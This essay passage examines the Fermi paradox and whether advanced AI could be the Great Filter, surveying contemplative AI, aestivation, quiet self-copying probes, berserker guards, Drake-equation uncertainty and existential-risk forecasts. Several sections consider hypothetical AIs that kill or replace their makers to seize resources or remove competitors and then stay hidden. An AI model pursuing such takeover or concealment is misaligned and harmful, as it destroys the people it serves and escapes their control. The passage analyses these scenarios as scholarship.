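The long lifespans make Hart's problem harder. Suppose that 50 million contemplative AIs have each existed for an average of 2.5 billion years. For there to be at least an even chance that none has begun to expand, each AI's chance of starting in any given year must be less than about 1 in 180 quadrillion. An AI that preserves its goals might well remain contemplative forever, but then all 50 million must have started out that way.

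Walton, an earth scientist, argues that machines wouldn't escape natural selection. Selection acts on anything that copies itself, as long as the copies inherit differences that affect how many further copies they make. An AI spread over many stars would struggle to keep its copies identical, since messages between them take years and each copy has to adapt to local materials. The varieties that spread best would become more common.

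This would not make an AI expand if it had never copied itself, and Walton accepts that an AI determined to avoid evolution could do so by staying at home. But the same point helps to answer Gros, whose *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe* questions the assumption that a civilisation dedicated to expansion remains so for ever. Gros finds that without this assumption, the Galaxy could contain a substantial and stable population of expanding civilisations. Some branches of an expanding AI might stop, but those that continued would found all the later branches, and their copies would tend to inherit whatever kept them expanding.

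Walton also finds it hard to believe that an AI would be aggressive enough to wipe out its makers and then show no interest in expanding. Whether these conflict depends on why it killed them. If it wanted their energy and land, as in Garrett's example, the same motive would take it to the other planets and then to the stars. If it wanted to be safe, it might also have reason to expand, because AIs built on other planets could threaten it too. It might be more likely to stay at home if its makers had merely been in the way of something urgent or local, such as a task with a deadline.

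Rees and Livio avoid this conflict because their machines may inherit a planet peacefully. For a peaceful succession to explain the silence, every AI must still stay at home or keep out of sight, and the explanation no longer depends on anything AI does to its makers.

### Reasons to turn inward or wait

If expansion were a mistake that any intelligent machine would recognise, uniform behaviour would be less surprising. Ivliev reports that the astrophysicist Sergei Popov proposed something like this in 2026. In Popov's account, civilisations hand strategic decisions to AI as they become too complex for their members to manage. If the main motives for crossing the Galaxy are prestige and romance, a rational AI will find the project unattractive.

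Ivliev agrees that AI might put an end to heroic voyages, but replies that what is rational depends on one's goals. A civilisation that wants to preserve its knowledge, study living planets or protect itself against disaster has practical reasons to send out probes. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips also has a reason to send them, because it needs iron. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that greater intelligence would not make it abandon that goal. Popov's argument works best for civilisations that still control their AI and have nothing to gain in space except glory.

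The futurist John Smart's transcension hypothesis, in Ivliev's summary, is that advanced civilisations may turn towards dense, efficient computation instead of colonising space. The hypothesis gives a physical reason to stay small, because distance slows thought. A signal crosses a computer one metre wide in about three billionths of a second but takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, so a mind spread over several stars would be extremely slow.

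Physics is the same everywhere, so many civilisations might prefer compact computers. Even if they did their thinking in a compact space, they could still collect material from elsewhere or keep copies at a distance. Ivliev points out that concentrated computing is vulnerable to a local catastrophe, and that a civilisation could devote nearly all its resources to the centre and still spare a tiny fraction for backups elsewhere. An AI with a goal other than thinking would have even less reason to stay compact.

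A third possibility is that the machines are waiting. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017 that civilisations might aestivate, which means sleeping through the hot season. Erasing one bit of information releases an amount of heat that is at least

kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the heat. Empty space is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, which makes the minimum 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit. If T is ten times lower, the same energy erases ten times as many bits. Space cools as it expands, so a civilisation that stored its energy until the very distant future might do about 10³⁰ times as much computing with it as it could now.

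Ivliev notes that critics have raised objections based on thermodynamics and opportunity cost. According to the thermodynamic objection, a computer can get rid of its disorder by passing it to matter that is not yet in equilibrium, one bit for one bit, instead of by warming empty space. That rate doesn't improve as space cools, so there may be no benefit in waiting while the universe still contains so much usable matter.

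Even if waiting is worthwhile, an AI that went to sleep immediately would lose resources. Stars are burning fuel that it could use later, and the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of its reach, as Armstrong and Sandberg calculated for their proposed probes. An AI that planned to do its computing in the far future would want to gather matter now, and perhaps put out the stars. Rivals could also take its stores while it slept. So although aestivation explains well why an AI might not use energy, it doesn't explain well why the AI wouldn't collect any.

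### Small and quiet probes

*Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) uses simulations based on Drake's equation, and in most of them artificial intelligence dominates the Milky Way. It spreads much faster than the organisms that built it, by long jumps followed by local expansion. If it found an unrelated biological species, it would probably leave the species alone, seeing it as neither a threat nor a resource. The study offers this as a resolution of the Fermi paradox.

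This could explain why nobody has contacted us, but not why we see no machines if they are nearly everywhere. Even if we are useless to them, Mercury and the asteroids wouldn't be. For us to see nothing, the machines would have to use so little of what they found that we couldn't detect any change.

Ivliev expects a careful AI to send light probes that hibernate for long periods, communicate rarely, avoid living planets and make only a limited number of copies. A programme that launched one probe a year could visit 10,000 stars within 100 light-years in 10,000 years. If each successful probe produced two or three more, the network would have between a million and a billion stations within a few million years.

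Ivliev gives a condition under which sending such backups is rational:

pV > c

Here p is the chance, per billion years, of a catastrophe that would end a civilisation confined to one place. V is how much the civilisation values its survival and the preservation of its knowledge, and c is the fraction of its energy budget that the backups would use. Because c is tiny for a civilisation with automated space industry, Ivliev thinks even a small risk would justify some probes. The condition only has to hold for one civilisation, because one that sends out probes is enough to undermine the idea that they all stay at home.

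The inequality leaves out two things that might matter more than the cost. A backup might fail in the same catastrophe, and it might become a danger itself. Let r be the chance that the backups save what the civilisation values when catastrophe strikes, and q the chance that they cause a disaster that would not otherwise have happened. If p is small, the condition becomes roughly

(pr − q)V > c

Suppose that p is 1 in 1,000, r is one half, V is 1 and c is one billionth. If q is zero, the backups are worth 500,000 times c. If q is 1 in 1,000, they do more harm than good, even if c is zero. An AI that feared its own distant copies could therefore rationally stay at home. Ivliev proposes limiting how much the probes can copy themselves and checking them regularly, which would reduce q, but different AIs would judge the remaining risk differently.

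Backups also don't require many stars. If each of five sites has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction, the chance of losing them all is one in a million billion. An AI that accepted a good enough chance of survival could stop at five sites, and we would probably never notice it.

Ivliev argues that if even one old civilisation with automated space industry had existed within reach, we should expect to find its probes in our solar system or nearby. We have found none, which Ivliev takes as a sign that no such civilisation arose and that the filter therefore lies before that stage. But Ivliev's own numbers weaken this inference. If a billion stations were scattered at random among the Galaxy's hundred billion stars, the chance of one being here would be about 1 in 100. With a million stations, it would be 1 in 100,000. A single network could easily have no station in our solar system,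 and we could not see small inactive machines around other stars.

A thousand networks of a billion stations each would put about ten stations in our solar system. We might not have found those either, so Ivliev recommends searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits.

Quiet probes are the most believable way for a surviving AI to escape notice, because they let it keep some of the benefits of expansion. But Ivliev's objection to universal restraint also applies to universal quietness. If a small minority of civilisations can be expected to send out probes, a small minority of those might build something that captures all the energy it can, and one such system in our Galaxy would be enough to visibly change the sky.

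### Machines that stop the others

That demand would be much easier to meet if the first AI to spread prevented the rest from expanding. In 1983 the physicist and novelist David Brin considered "deadly probes", self-copying machines that seek out new civilisations and destroy them. They are often called berserkers, after the machines in Fred Saberhagen's science fiction. Brin pointed out that somebody needs to build them only once, and they then keep the Galaxy quiet by themselves, whatever later civilisations are like.

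Guards have a great advantage over contemplative machines as an explanation, because only the first expander has to be one. Suppose that only 1 in 100 expanders would be a guard of this kind, and that the rest would consume everything in reach. If ten expanders arose and none interfered with the others, the chance that all ten were guards would be 10⁻²⁰. If the first one to spread controls the Galaxy afterwards, the chance is 1 in 100. The first expander does need enough of a lead to cross the Galaxy before any other sets out.

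The guards also have to be closely spaced throughout the Galaxy. A civilisation's radio signals take a time d/c to reach a guard at distance d, and a weapon travelling at speed v then takes d/v to reach the civilisation. Suppose that a species sends detectable signals for 200 years before it can launch its own self-copying probes. If the weapon travels at a tenth of light speed, a guard must be within about 18 light-years to stop the species in time. Using Ivliev's figure of 10,000 stars within 100 light-years, this requires at least one station for every 60 stars, or more than 1.5 billion in the Galaxy. Even at half the speed of light, it requires more than 30 million. The guards would be expanders themselves, with a network as large as the ones Ivliev describes, and they too would have to use very little energy.

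Our survival is weak evidence against guards that respond to radio. Earth has had powerful transmitters for only about 80 years, so a weapon travelling at a tenth of light speed could have reached us by now only if it came from within about 7 light-years, where there are very few stars. Our survival is much stronger evidence against machines that destroy all life. Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for more than 2 billion years, which a good telescope could have detected from far away, yet nothing has sterilised the planet.

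Machines that merely restrain newcomers, for example by intercepting their probes, would be even harder to rule out. They could let a species like ours live for millions of years and act only when it tried to leave.

Bailey (2023), in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, compares advanced AI to a second intelligent species on the same planet, and notes that the Neanderthals fared badly when modern humans arrived. Bailey thinks there may be room for only one most intelligent species. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies that AIs would have reason to compete with their makers. Bailey suggests that the Great Filter might be an earlier species' AI, now moving through the cosmos and killing off any biological competitors that reveal themselves.

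But if Bailey's AI killed its competitors for resources, it would presumably use those resources, which would make it visible. An AI that stayed hidden would need a more unusual goal, such as preventing rivals while attracting as little attention as possible. Its makers might have given it that goal out of fear, and if they defined "rival" badly, it could then have destroyed them too.

Hunters that attack other probes are a different matter, because they depend on their prey. In the standard equations for predators and prey, with x probes and y hunters,

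dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = exy − my

Here a is the rate at which probes multiply, b is how readily hunters catch them, e is how much each catch helps the hunters multiply, and m is the rate at which hunters break down. The number of hunters is steady when the number of probes, x, equals m/e. If there are fewer probes than that, the hunters decline and the probes recover. This may help to explain why predators made so little difference in Forgan's 2019 simulation, which applied equations of this type to a network of stars. A guard powered by starlight wouldn't need to catch anything, so it could avoid this limit. But it would have to keep guarding for billions of years without any reward, while selection favoured faulty copies that stopped guarding and put the effort into multiplying.

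Guards that stay in one galaxy can keep only that galaxy quiet. If expanders were common and 99% of them used all the energy within reach, their machines should fill about 99% of galaxies, but the infrared survey of 100,000 galaxies found no clear case. So either guards also reached those galaxies before any louder expander did, or expanders are rare and the Milky Way probably never needed guards.

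## The two filters compared

A danger can be serious for us and still fail to explain the Fermi paradox. Bostrom's test, which Centauri Dreams quotes, is whether the danger could destroy "virtually any sufficiently advanced civilization". The table applies this test and three others to self-destruction, fast-expanding AI and silent AI. It is based on the assumption that a million civilisations have reached our stage, near enough and early enough for us to have seen any expansion.

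| Explanation | What has to be true | What remains | What we should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War and disease | Fewer than about 1 civilisation in 1.4 million goes on to expand | Ruins, and perhaps survivors or a second intelligent species | Living planets, a few short-lived traces of disaster, no large-scale technology | Any old civilisation, or signs that self-sufficient settlements usually come before the worst weapons |
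| Fast-expanding AI | Nearly every expander travels at close to the speed of light | Machines that fill whole galaxies | Nothing until shortly before they arrive | A slow expander, or a practical speed limit well below that of light |
| Silent AI | Fewer than about 1 civilisation in 1.4 million leads to an expander, whether makers or machines | Dead machines, compact computers or quiet probes | Untouched stars, and perhaps one small machine nearby | A machine civilisation that uses a lot of energy, or signs that AIs reliably seek more resources and can supply themselves |

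Of the three explanations, only fast-expanding AI doesn't require something to stop civilizations. It is also the easiest to test from Earth, because engineers may learn how fast a probe can go. The other two, war and AI that stays home, predict nearly the same sky but are hard to believe for different reasons. War would have to be far more thorough than any war we know how to model to explain the silence. Even if AI thoroughly removed its makers, we would still need to explain why almost no AI expands into space.

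Both filters also have to act early enough. According to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), a filter that comes after a civilisation has built self-replicating probes is irrelevant to the paradox. The probes can keep spreading whatever happens to the civilisation.

### How the filters leak together

A civilisation could escape war and then build an AI, so the two dangers need a joint calculation. Let N again be the number of civilisations that have reached our stage. Let h be the share that expand without an AI replacing them, a the share that produce a self-sustaining AI that does replace them, and e the share of those AIs that expand visibly. The expected number of visible expanders is

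N(h + ae)

Suppose war stops 99% of a million civilisations and AI replaces its makers in the other 10,000. Then h is zero and a is 0.01. If one AI in a thousand expands, we should expect ten to expand, and the chance that none does is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

| War stops | Civilisations left for AI to replace | Empty sky if 1 AI in 10 expands | If 1 in 1,000 expands | If 1 in a million expands |
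|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | about 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 1 in 22,000 | 99% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 1 in 22,000 | 90% | 99.99% |
| 99.9999% | 1 | 90% | 99.9% | practically 100% |

With one AI in a thousand expanding, war would have to stop about 99.93% of civilisations for an even chance of an empty sky.

AI could make war a stronger or weaker explanation, depending on what the 10,000 survivors would have done without it. If they would all have stayed at home, AI adds ten expanders where there would have been none. If one in ten would have settled other stars, AI cuts the number of expanders from a thousand to ten. So AI strengthens the war explanation only if it is less likely to spread than the makers it replaces. It seems more likely to spread, because machines need no air or food, and more resources would help with many of the goals they might have.

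Silent AI is the exception, because the fractions of civilisations that survive each filter then multiply. Three independent dangers that each stop 99% of civilisations leave one in a million, and twenty that each stop half leave about the same. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) considers repeated dangers as an alternative to one overwhelming filter. It suggests that gamma-ray bursts may be the closest known candidate for a single Great Filter, although even these might not qualify.

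Whether a civilisation survives one danger is probably related to whether it survives the next, but multiplying the survival rates like this assumes the two are unrelated. Suppose that 1% of civilisations survive their weapons and 1% survive their AI. Out of a million, 100 would survive both if the outcomes were unrelated, but 10,000 would if the same cautious 1% survived each time.

### Whether we need a late filter at all

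All of this assumes that there were many civilisations to stop. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that we have never had good reason to be sure of that. People usually put a single best guess for each term into Drake's equation, as if the values were known.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we set every factor to its average, 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have 100 civilisations. The chance that it is empty is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because some draws contain several very small factors, a possibility that using only the averages leaves out.

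The most uncertain factor in the Drake equation is the share of suitable planets where life begins. Sandberg and colleagues treat the origin of life as a chemical event that happens at some rate per unit of volume and time. They think the time available is uncertain by a factor of a thousand and the volume of suitable chemicals by a factor of at least 10²⁰. The rate could be almost anything, since life may have needed a particular long molecule to form by chance. They give the expected number of origins of life per planet a median of one and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. That distribution implies about a 16% chance that life begins on fewer than one planet in 10⁵⁰.

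The resulting average is 27 million detectable civilisations in the Galaxy, but the median is only 0.32. Sandberg and colleagues therefore give a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy before accounting for the silence. They then add different kinds of evidence.

| What we count as evidence | Alone in the Galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation found among 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
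| No civilisation within about 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in the infrared survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No settlers have reached us | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row, though the most striking, can't be used against a late filter, because its formula counts every detectable civilisation as one that would settle the Galaxy and so assumes that no filter stops them. The first row is the better argument because it doesn't depend on the silence. If there was always about an even chance that we were alone in the Galaxy, finding it empty is not very surprising, and we don't need war or AI to explain it.

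Sandberg and colleagues also conclude that the silence is very weak evidence about our own future. When we learn that a product of several factors is small, we should mostly lower our estimates of the factors we knew least about. Suppose the early steps could reduce the odds of a detectable civilization by anything from zero to 40 factors of ten, the late steps by anything from zero to ten, and the silence requires at least 22 in total. If every value was equally likely beforehand, the average for the early steps rises from 20 to about 28, but for the late steps only from 5 to 5.4.

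The conclusion fails if the early steps are uncertain by less than about seven factors of ten, or if the share of civilisations that become detectable is radically uncertain. In the model, that share is never below 1 in 100 and civilisations last at least 100 years on average. This excludes a law that silently ends practically every civilisation, which the war and AI explanations both propose. If the late steps in the simpler example could also supply up to 40 factors of ten, both averages would rise equally, from 20 to about 22. Sandberg and colleagues argue well against inferring such a law from the silence alone, but their figures don't test whether one exists.

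Critics have mostly objected to the range for the origin of life. A share of planets can't exceed one but can be arbitrarily small, so almost any added uncertainty makes life look rarer. Even discovering that life could use several chemistries might widen the range and so lower the estimate. One critic instead put the share of planets with life between 1 in 100 and 1, and made a few other values slightly more optimistic. The chance that we are alone then fell to 6% for the Galaxy and practically zero for the observable universe.

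That narrower range relies partly on how soon life appeared on Earth. In 2002 Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis inferred from this, with 95% confidence, that life arises on at least 13% of similar planets. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) objects that they started by assuming that every share of planets between 0 and 1 was equally likely. Although this assumption sounds neutral, it gives a share below one in a million only a one-in-a-million chance before any evidence is considered.

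The biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested a different starting point in 1932. If we drop samples of an unknown compound into many beakers of water, we should expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or nearly none, since conditions in the beakers are so similar. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) applies this reasoning to planets, where it would seem contrived for life to start in about half the cases. This makes a moderate late filter harder to defend. The filter has to be enormously strong if life and intelligence arise nearly everywhere, and it isn't needed to explain the silence if they arise nearly nowhere.

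*The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki, 2016) allows for even smaller chances than Sandberg and colleagues do, and finds that we are probably isolated but shouldn't be confident of it. That seems about right. The criticism shows that 52% is not a measurement, but it gives no reason to be sure that civilisations are common, which the case for a late filter needs.

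Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, thinks that we are certain to learn something about humanity's future from the correct resolution. Knowing which explanation is correct would be very informative, even though we can't infer it from the silence.

### What finding alien life would change

New evidence could settle more than the silence does. Bostrom hoped that Mars would prove sterile, because life there would point to a late filter. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Verendel and Häggström, 2015) examines whether such a discovery would be bad news for humanity.

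Verendel and Häggström's model has three unknown probabilities. A suitable planet develops simple life with probability r, simple life leads to a civilisation like ours with probability s, and that civilisation becomes visible across the universe with probability q. The silence means that none of N planets has completed all three steps, which has probability (1 − rsq)^N. Finding simple life on one other planet multiplies the weight of each combination of r, s and q by r. They follow Bostrom in not counting our own existence as evidence, because every observer would find that their own species had evolved.

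They tried three starting assumptions. The table shows what each implies for the average value of q if N is 10²².

| Starting assumption | Average q after the silence | After also finding simple life |
|---|---|---|
| Every value of r, s and q between 0 and 1 is equally likely | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| Every factor of ten down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is equally likely | 0.42% | 0.35% |
| The same, but r, s and q are always equal | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 43 million |

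In the first two cases, finding alien life is bad news, as Hanson and Bostrom argued. Finding another civilisation at our own level would be far worse, and would cut the average q to less than 10⁻¹⁸ in both cases. In the third case, finding simple life is good news, because the case assumes that a universe more likely to produce life is also more likely to produce expanders. Verendel and Häggström think this assumption is too extreme, but they prove that a milder version has the same effect. The good news is still rather bleak, because q rises more than a hundredfold but only to 1 in 43 million.

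q differs from our chance of survival, because a species counts as a success if its AI kills everyone and then rebuilds the Galaxy, but as a failure if it lives quietly at home for a billion years. War and silent AI both lower q, while an AI that spreads raises it.

This is why the economist James Miller treats a filter ahead of us and a hostile AI as rival dangers. Miller and Felton (2017) applied Bayes' rule to the paradox in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management*. In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller (2018) considered a case in which we have convincing evidence of both dangers but know that at most one can be real. He found that we might be better off than if we had evidence of only one.

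A simple case shows how evidence of both dangers could be less worrying than evidence of only one. Suppose our methods for detecting dangers are either perfect or so oversensitive that they find danger everywhere. If they find only one of the two dangers, they must be perfect, and we are in trouble. If they find both, they must be oversensitive, so we have learned nothing about either danger and can return to our earlier beliefs. This argument applies only to an AI that would spread visibly. A silent AI could be the filter, so evidence of both dangers would not be contradictory.

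In a lecture summarized in *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future* (2020), Miller compares humanity to a climber who believes that everyone else who tried the mountain died on it. Such a climber should worry. But if life is rare enough, no other civilization has existed to attempt the climb.

### A few per cent a century

Estimates of our own risk come mostly from evidence on Earth. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) within a hundred years at 1 in 6 (recounted in New Space Economy's *The Human Predicament*). He put the risk from AI at 1 in 10, from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000.

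Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 169 people. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes some as experts on the dangers and others as "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They forecast alone and in groups, with rewards for persuading one another. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and months of debate barely narrowed the gap between the two groups' forecasts.

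How the dangers rank depends on how severe a disaster must be to count. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, AI about 2% and engineered pathogens 0.8%. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* notes that the main tournament had no question about extinction from disease, because its funders worried that discussing it might spread dangerous information.

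Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the advances in AI that then happened, and the experts 24.6%. This is a reason to trust the lower extinction figure less, though a forecaster can be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about whether it kills people. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who predict the next few years well are any better at longer forecasts.

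In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform nearly all professionals at mainly non-physical work by 2050, assuming it happens this century. According to the summary of Miller's lecture, galactic colonisation will start in 2614 at the earliest. If both dates are roughly right, humanity will have to live with advanced AI for more than five centuries before galactic colonisation can begin.

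Suppose the danger stays constant. The table shows how many civilisations with our level of risk would survive 600 years of it, and how long it would have to last for only one in a million to survive.

| Chance of extinction per century | Share that survive 600 years | Time until one in a million is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 98% | 360,000 years |
| 3% | 83% | 45,000 years |
| 1 in 6 | 33% | 7,600 years |
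| 50% | 1.6% | 2,000 years |
| 90% | 1 in a million | 600 years |

Even with a 1 in 6 risk of catastrophe per century, about a third of civilisations would survive for 600 years. A filter that has only those 600 years to work needs a risk of about 90% per century. If nuclear war carried that risk, humanity would have had about a 1 in 6 chance of lasting the eighty years since the first bombs. *The Great Filter isn't magic either* makes the general point that every year without a nuclear war lowers the likelihood that one was nearly certain. The absence of a nuclear war is evidence because one would probably have left survivors to notice it, but eighty years is too short for that evidence to be strong.

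### What the silence adds to a forecast

A forecast of 3% could mean that AI kills about three civilisations in every hundred, or that there is a 3% chance that it kills practically all of them and a 97% chance that it kills none. A forecaster would give the same number for humanity in both cases. Only the second leaves any chance of a near-universal filter, but because the forecast could mean either, a low number doesn't rule one out.

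The silence can change the second kind of belief. Suppose someone gives a 3% chance to a law that every civilisation dies through war, disease or silent AI and leaves nothing visible. They give another 3% to a law that AI replaces nearly all the civilisations that build it and then spreads visibly. If neither law holds, they expect one civilisation in a hundred to expand. They also think either a million civilisations have reached our stage or we are the only one.

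| Confidence beforehand that there were a million civilisations | Silent death, after seeing an empty sky | AI that replaces its makers and spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% rises to 5.8% | 3% falls to 2.9% |
| 90% | 3% rises to 24% | 3% falls to 2.4% |
| 99% | 3% rises to 76% | 3% falls to 0.8% |

The first row is about right for someone as unsure about other civilisations as Sandberg and colleagues. The silence roughly doubles the probability they should give to an extinction that leaves the Galaxy silent, and barely changes that of an AI that spreads. The silence should outweigh what is known about weapons, pathogens and AI only for people who were already confident that the Galaxy is full of civilisations.

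The table doesn't count our own existence as evidence about how common civilisations are. Under SIA, a hypothesis with a million civilisations at our stage would get a million times the weight of a hypothesis with one, and silent death would become almost certain in all three rows. Someone who accepts SIA and considers only these options should be very pessimistic about expansion. They should be less sure about extinction if they also consider a law by which every civilisation survives and stays at home, because SIA and the empty sky would favour that law just as strongly.

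In the discussion of *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, its author argued that it would be oddly specific behavior for an AI to destroy its makers and then stop before anyone could see it, so a filter ahead of us is no particular reason to fear AI. A reader replied that even if some other filter lies ahead, people would be better off safe and in control when they reach it.
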